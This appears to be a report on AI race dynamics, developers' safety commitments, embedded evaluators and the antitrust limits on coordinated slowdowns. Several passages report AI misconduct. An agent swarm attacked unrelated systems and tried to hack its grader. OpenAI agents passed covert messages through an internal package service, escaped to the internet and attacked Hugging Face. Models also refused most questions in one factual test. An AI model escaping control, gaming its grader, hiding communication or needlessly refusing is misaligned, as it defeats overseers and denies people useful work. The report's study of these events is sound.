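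Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed admission, a review of the company's own conduct that lists four ways it fell short during the first year of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which it later relaxed. It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

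In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It explained that the relevant dangers did not depend much on such insiders stealing a model. This is plausible, and Anthropic recorded both the change and what the earlier version had excluded in the policy's changelog.

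Most of these cases concern missing paperwork, and none is known to have caused harm. Except for the reports of shortened testing, there is also little direct evidence that competition was the cause, since a team can miss a deadline simply because it is overworked. Still, Google relied on its own understanding of "experimental" and OpenAI on its own understanding of "frontier", and a company can easily avoid a commitment when it also decides what the words mean.

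### An experiment on copying a careless rival

It is hard to learn from company records whether one developer's carelessness encourages another's. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the question with people recruited online. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other person. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and could then see each other's choice.

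A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round. Against a Safe rival, a Safe move earned 1 point and an Unsafe move 2.4. Against an Unsafe rival, they earned 0.6 and 2. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time ran a 30% risk.

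Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Their preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

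The strongest other pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the four versions of the main analysis that included the rival's last move, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if that move was Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to roughly 65–70%. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs who were careless from the start.

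The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind significantly increased Unsafe choices in only one of those four versions, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It applied when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those in the lead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

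Participants in an online game with small stakes are a rough substitute for a company with a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect. They saw every move their rival made, whereas a developer may learn of a rival's shortcut months later or never. The setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk. A developer whose mistake would mostly hurt strangers has less reason to be careful than these players had, though it also answers to regulators and staff. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to a careless rival by becoming careless, but the size of the effect in a real company could be quite different.

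### When two firms can restrain each other

The same tendency to respond to a rival can also support restraint, if each firm goes slowly only as long as the other does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when this is possible. In their model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, so firms at full speed outpace it. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

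A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep exactly to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk of disaster. Racing thus brings extra growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) at the price of a hazard *λ*, the rate at which disasters strike. When the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, joint pacing is at least as profitable as joint racing if

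*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If a firm's rival will race no matter what, the firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* by slowing down and gains nothing from the rival in return. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome as long as *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard lies between these two limits, pacing and racing are both stable, and each firm does whatever the other does.

Suppose *α* is 0.6 a year, *β* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5. The lower limit is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year, and the upper limit is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% a year. The table below also uses a discount rate of 25% and gives each firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit. The last column shows how long a firm could hide its progress before joint pacing became unsustainable.

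| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Stable outcome if progress is visible | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing | None |
| 12% | 6.7 | 5.9 | Either | About 8 months |
| 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | Either | About 3 years 8 months |
| 35% | 6.7 | 2.5 | Pacing | Any |

These numbers are invented, and the simple calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant once the firms pass the threshold. If the hazard grows as they move further ahead of safety, *λ* has to be an average that gives racing the same value as the growing hazard would.

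Two firms can still race when the inequality holds, even though both would then be better off pacing. At a hazard of 12% or 20%, each would prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its racing rival catches up. Its value is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

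Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that pace give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%, and at a hazard of 20% only pacing remains stable. Restraint is harder if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because the firms would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they would keep racing. Restraint also depends on the firms recognising the danger. In the model, both firms know the hazard, but real firms that believed it was 5% would race even if it was 20%.

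Developers know what their internal models can do before anyone else does, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. At a hazard of 12%, joint pacing survives if firms see each other's progress within eight months, but at 11% they would need to see it within four. Fudenberg and Koh also find that any delay in seeing a rival's progress leaves joint racing possible, even where the danger is high enough to rule it out between firms that see everything immediately.

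The model includes only two firms, and a third firm that ignored their arrangement could undo it. The model also counts a disaster only as lost profit. Firms that also cared about the public would find restraint easier to sustain.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting such evaluators in an essay about slowing AI development. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

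Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such access could add. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testers cannot see from outside, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model.

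Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

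OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, with limits on what they may see, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research is allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can find out what it was unable to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, although it may satisfy the White House Accord. If it does fall short of the pledge, OpenAI narrowed a promise of employee-like access in about nine weeks.

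An evaluator can support mutual restraint only if each company learns something about its rival. Anthropic says it can't publish some information about computing power and training because it is commercially sensitive, but a competitor would need that kind of information to know whether Anthropic was speeding up. METR, which now works with both companies, could in principle tell each one whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing any secrets, if its contracts allowed this. None of the arrangements announced so far gives it that task.

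Evaluators can also inform the public. In the year before October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic on several reviews of the company's risk reports. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers see nearly everything the company removes from the public version of a report. They judge whether the removals were justified and may publish their disagreements.

Anthropic reported that the risk was low, and METR's review added that this judgment could become false as models improve, even if nothing else at the company changed. The review did not oblige Anthropic to act, however. Under the company's policy, outside reviewers may publish their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk, but Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to proceed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not influence such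 decisions.

Competitors can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than its own models with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on many measures. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

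A rival has the skill to find weaknesses and a motive to look for them. It also has a motive to exaggerate them, though in this case each company reported good results for the other as well as bad ones. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so neither company learned what the other was developing. Either company could also decline to take part in another round.

### What nuclear operators and chemical companies did differently

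Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters, with different results. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear operator, because the public and the government blamed the whole industry. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. Its inspectors, who include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade.

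INPO cannot close a plant, but a bad grade has consequences. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system with its power to order a shutdown.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, shows how much that last power mattered. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's warnings led to change only after a regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

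Safety at American plants improved greatly after 1979, but the Commission also tightened its rules, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO. The system does not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the Commission had missed the damage.

The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1988, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main association had to accept codes of good practice. For many years they reported on their own progress, and the association did not require outside audits or expel members that fell short.

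King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme's effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using pollution data from 1987 to 1996. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme, and that heavier polluters were more likely to join. Companies with bad records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and they could keep that benefit without reducing their pollution. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

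Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, covered the years 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimated that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Under a voluntary AI standard, developers might likewise have good reason to keep rules that stop a model from wrecking their own systems, but less reason to keep rules that protect strangers from a pathogen made with the model's help.

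Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were also regional monopolies, so an operator that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose customers to another operator, and it could share its methods freely. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would probably need stronger sanctions than INPO's to achieve the same restraint.

The penalty needed to deter developers from breaking the rules depends on how often evaluators catch them. In the payoff table at the start of this reference, cutting safety gains a developer 20 whatever its rival does. To offset that gain, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 20. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 40. If they catch a tenth, it must be at least 200, which is twice the value of the whole market.

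Embedded evaluators make detection more likely, but a company that receives a bad review today risks mainly embarrassment. California's fine for breaking a published framework is small for companies of this size, and they can avoid it by rewriting the framework first. The penalty at Peach Bottom was closure of the plant, and the equivalent for an AI developer would be losing the right to train or sell a model until an outside body was satisfied. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to impose such a penalty.

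## Agreements to slow down together, and what competition law allows

Two developers that would both rather go slower could sign a contract that sets a common pace and a penalty for exceeding it. In most industries, such a contract would be illegal, because competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

The earlier payoff table also describes a price war. If A and B choose between a high price and a low one, each earns more by undercutting the other, so both cut prices and end up worse off. Customers benefit, so the law stops A and B from agreeing to keep prices high. When the same incentives lead A and B to cut safety instead, the result harms customers and everyone else. But a slower release can both prevent an accident and keep an old product expensive, so it is hard to permit agreements that improve safety without also permitting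 ones that keep prices high.

### What Dario Amodei proposed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

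Under the proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

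The plan has three steps. The first is the pledge to host embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the request to Washington was for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these talks but would not need to take part.

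The third step is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all China. ABC News describes the levels of agreement that Amodei set out. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require every model to pass tests for hacking and biological risks before release, perhaps under a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares the last to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

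Neither government gains much if criminals can use AI to make pathogens, so each would give up little by banning that use. A limit on the pace of AI development would require both to give up some military and economic advantage, and each would need to see inside the other's data centres to know whether the other was complying.

Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a new hotline that the United States and China can use to report AI incidents to each other. He also asked Washington to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates.

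### What the other companies endorsed

Three rival leaders responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

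Altman went furthest, promising to match the pledge on evaluators. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay in general terms but committed their companies to nothing specific. Nobody named a speed, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant.

OpenAI had published its own position a few days before. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. It said it was willing to work with other frontier developers with or without government support, and that it would argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman later said that progress under pacing would still be rapid, but slower than it could be because safety cases and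 monitoring are expensive.

In September 2026, the three leading companies and one close competitor supported a coordinated slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed the idea, and no Chinese developer joined the supporters.

### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

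A leader gains if a rule freezes everyone in their present order, but it also gives up the chance to pull further ahead, and if the rule binds only the leaders, the companies behind them catch up. A company could also refuse Sacks's dare and still sincerely want a common rule, because accepting the dare would mean proving that it wants the best joint outcome by taking care alone, which is the worst outcome for a developer in the payoff table.

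Competition from China limits the plan more than either of these objections does. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Epoch AI estimates that lead at seven months. If American companies dropped to half speed and Chinese ones carried on as before, a seven-month lead would disappear after 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 28 months. Either way, American companies could delay their own progress by a total of only seven months before Chinese ones caught up.

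That is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models. If they don't, the second step of the plan can't have its intended benefit without the third.

President Donald Trump was also hostile at first. On 14 September, two days after the essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Any waiver or speed limit would need his administration's help, and ABC News describes the administration as determined not to lose its advantage over China.

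### The White House Accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of six companies, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the agreement's text.

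Each company promises four layers of control and audit. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else.

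The Accord settles only which dangers to cover, the first question a common standard has to answer. It sets no capability threshold or common test, and it does not require a company to stop if a model fails. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass its audit with weak controls that work as designed.

The Accord also has no penalties and, as Gan observed, no limit on speed. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". In effect, the six companies have made separate promises, and none has agreed to hold back in return for restraint by another.

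Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, supported the Accord. He described it to the press as "a start" that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, called the document a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

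The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

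The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. The standards are also internal, so the six companies may write six different ones. Stan adds that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

The Accord creates little antitrust risk because it restricts nobody's output. A limit on speed would create more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without considering whether they did any good. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

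Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three stages. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a product better or creating one that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

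This rule often allows technical standards. If every developer reports the results of the same biological test, customers can compare models more easily and a small developer can show that its model is as safe as a famous one. The rule can also allow joint research, since it may produce safety tools that no single company would pay for.

An agreement to slow down is harder to defend, because its main justification is that competition makes developers careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and that Congress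 must decide whether competition in an industry is too dangerous.

AI developers could try to argue that their case differs from the engineers'. The engineers banned all early discussion of price, even on harmless projects, whereas a pause could apply only to a model that had failed a particular test. Developers could also argue that customers value a model more if it wasn't rushed. Courts have little experience with dangers this large, so the outcome is uncertain.

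The government has also sued companies that it believed had used cooperation on safety as a cover for collusion. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had set up a joint programme to research the controls and share patents, and the government alleged that they used it to make sure none of them introduced better equipment before the others. The carmakers settled later that year without admitting guilt.

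Federal officials, state governments, customers and competitors can all bring antitrust cases, so a developer that joined a pause could be sued even if the current administration did not object. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses. Criminal penalties include fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison for executives, although prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear cartel behaviour such as secret price-fixing.

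### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

The legal risk depends mostly on what each developer gives up.

| Agreement | What each developer gives up | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Secrecy about how it tests | Low |
| Common release tests | The freedom to sell a model that fails | Moderate, depending on who writes the tests |
| A joint pause | New models for a period | High |
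| A cap on research computing | Much of its ability to overtake the others | Highest, especially without an end date |

Congress has further reduced the legal risk of the first kind of agreement. Under a 1984 law on cooperative research, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of the venture, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The companies must still avoid discussing prices, customers and release plans unless the research requires it.

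Common release tests are riskier because competitors can write a test that their rivals will fail. In 1980, when an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic electrical conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused the manufacturers antitrust immunity. Closed developers could similarly use a monitoring requirement against open-weight rivals. Developers would be safer legally if an independent body wrote the tests, any company could take them, and each developer stayed free to apply stricter ones.

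A joint pause can resemble either a release test or a limit on output. Suppose two developers agree that neither will release a model that helps novices make pathogens until its filters pass a test. Each can release its model as soon as it has solved the problem, and still gains by solving it first. If they instead agree that neither will release anything for six months, neither can release early, however much safety work it does. A court would be more likely to rule against the second agreement.

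A cap on research computing restricts the competition that produces better models, and it could last indefinitely. The 1984 law doesn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, except as needed to protect each other's secrets. A and B would also have to show each other, or a third party, how much computing power they use for research. Exchanging such commercially sensitive information can itself be an antitrust problem.

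A lawyer could reasonably put the last two in the opposite order. A cap leaves A and B free to sell everything they already have, compete on price and look for methods that need fewer chips. A pause on releases immediately keeps new products from customers.

The agreements that are legally easiest to make do the least to curb the race between developers. Shared tests help careful developers find problems, but they do not change what a company gains by finishing first. Pauses and caps do change this, but they are the agreements for which developers would most need permission.

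### Two companies and a narrow danger

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and had told the government. The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

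OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) summarises a New York Times article reporting that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

The statement belongs near the top of the table above, because each company is withholding a dangerous kind of knowledge but both can still release new models as fast as they like and compete for the same customers. Competition law also covers agreements, so if each company had decided by itself to restrict the findings and only the announcement was joint, there might be no agreement to challenge.

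The example suggests that rivals can act together when the danger is specific and holding back loses them few sales. But an arrangement between two companies does not bind Google or anyone else whose models might find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

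### How much companies can do without a waiver

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, ABC News reported. He is right about most safety work, because a company can test its own models for longer, give evaluators access, publish its methods or delay a release without making an agreement with a rival. Sacks's dare is also lawful because it requires no such agreement.

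American courts do not treat it as illegal when competitors merely watch one another and behave alike, so the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model might need no waiver. But if an evaluator such as METR told each developer how fast the other was moving, a court might treat the evaluator as the channel for an illegal agreement. Public offers to slow down are also risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has in the past acted against companies that publicly invited a competitor to raise prices with them, even when the competitor did not accept.

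So Altman's point covers a great deal, but not an explicit limit on speed, which is the part of Amodei's second step that most needs legal permission.

### What a waiver would change

A narrow antitrust waiver would protect conversations about safety, while a broader one would also protect the agreement that came out of them. American courts do not enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so one developer could not sue another for exceeding an illegal limit. If the waiver made the limit lawful, the developers could write a penalty into the contract and collect it.

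The president's signature does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated the scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say it does not intend to challenge it, but customers and competitors can still sue.

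The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplying the country in emergencies, already offers a stronger defence against antitrust suits. Section 708 gives this defence to companies that follow voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic.

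This requires the attorney general to find in writing that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. Government officials must chair the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years. Governments would therefore have to do much more than allow the talks, which is all Amodei suggests they need to do. Nobody has tested whether a slowdown in AI research would qualify.

Congress could also impose the limit itself. If a law set the pace, there would be no agreement between the companies to sue over. Competitors may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people) and a duty to pace the frontier.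 The essay still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president had used the signing of the Accord to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Centralised development would also avoid the problem. American law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one actor, which cannot conspire with itself. If A and B merged, their former teams could agree on any pace they liked. But antitrust officials could try to block the merger, and they would have good grounds if it left customers with only one frontier developer.

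### The position in Europe

An American antitrust waiver would not protect the companies in the European Union, where the leading developers also sell their models. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU market, wherever the companies are based, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Companies could once ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement. Constantin explains that the EU abolished these individual exemptions in 2004, so it has no equivalent to the waiver that Amodei wants from Washington. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal and defend it later if someone objects. They must show that it brings real improvements, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions,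 but this does not bind a court.

Constantin adds that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. The Commission's general guidance is also fairly lenient towards technical standards if the process is open and transparent and nobody has to adopt the result. Common test methods could meet those conditions, but a binding limit on speed could not, because companies would have to follow it.

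A European case resembles the American one about pollution controls. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies could all have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. An AI safety standard could go wrong in the same way if developers agreed not to exceed it.

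### How an exemption could shelter a cartel

Suppose three developers each take in 100 a year and spend 40 of it on capability research, because none dares to spend less than the others. If they agree to cap that spending at 10, and their prices and sales stay the same, each keeps an extra 30. They would gain this money whether or not the research was dangerous, so their support for a cap is weak evidence that it is needed. Customers, meanwhile, would wait longer for better models.

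The details of a cap could also protect the largest companies. If each developer may use 10% of its chips for research, one with a million chips can use 100,000, while a newcomer with 50,000 can use only 5,000 and would probably never catch up. A limit of 20,000 research chips for each developer would let the newcomer narrow the gap, but the largest company would have much more reason to object. An exemption that let the leaders choose between these formulas in private would give Sacks and Karpf good reason to be suspicious.

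Supporters of an exemption can answer that forbidding a needed slowdown is the worse mistake, because the harm may be permanent. If a government allows a needless slowdown, people pay too much and get useful inventions late, but the government can end the exemption. This is a strong argument for some exemption, though it does not justify a broad one. A cap could cause both kinds of harm if the companies kept the savings as profit and did no extra safety work.

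A government could reduce that danger by attaching conditions to the exemption. It could have an outside body set the limit, apply the limit to newcomers on terms that let them compete, and make the exemption expire unless new evidence supports it. It could also require developers to use some of the computing power freed by the limit for safety research, and let each of them adopt stricter safeguards than the rest.

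## How a single project sets its safety standards, and how it can fail

A merged project would not need an exemption from competition law or have to bargain over a standard, because all its teams would answer to the same people. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C could all agree only on the weak standard that A would accept. If they merged, the project's leaders could choose the standard themselves. With C's leaders in charge, the project would have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. With A's in charge, C's caution would be lost and the chance would be 8%. Both are far below the combined 22.1% that the three developers faced under the weak standard, largely because only one organisation could fail.

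The director of a single project can order every team to run the same tests against the same baseline, which separate companies have not agreed to do. The director can inspect all of the work, since the teams have no trade secrets to keep from each other, and can stop everything without worrying that a competitor will carry on. But if the project's one rule is wrong, every team will follow it.

### A company that stopped its own training

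OpenAI used this kind of authority several times in 2026. Its experience shows how central control works inside one company, but not how a monopoly would behave, because OpenAI competes with other developers.

The pauses began after the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese-language account of the company's safety measures, agents that were supposed to work separately had used an internal service for software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The service broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

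OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Teams moved their work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The company admitted that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

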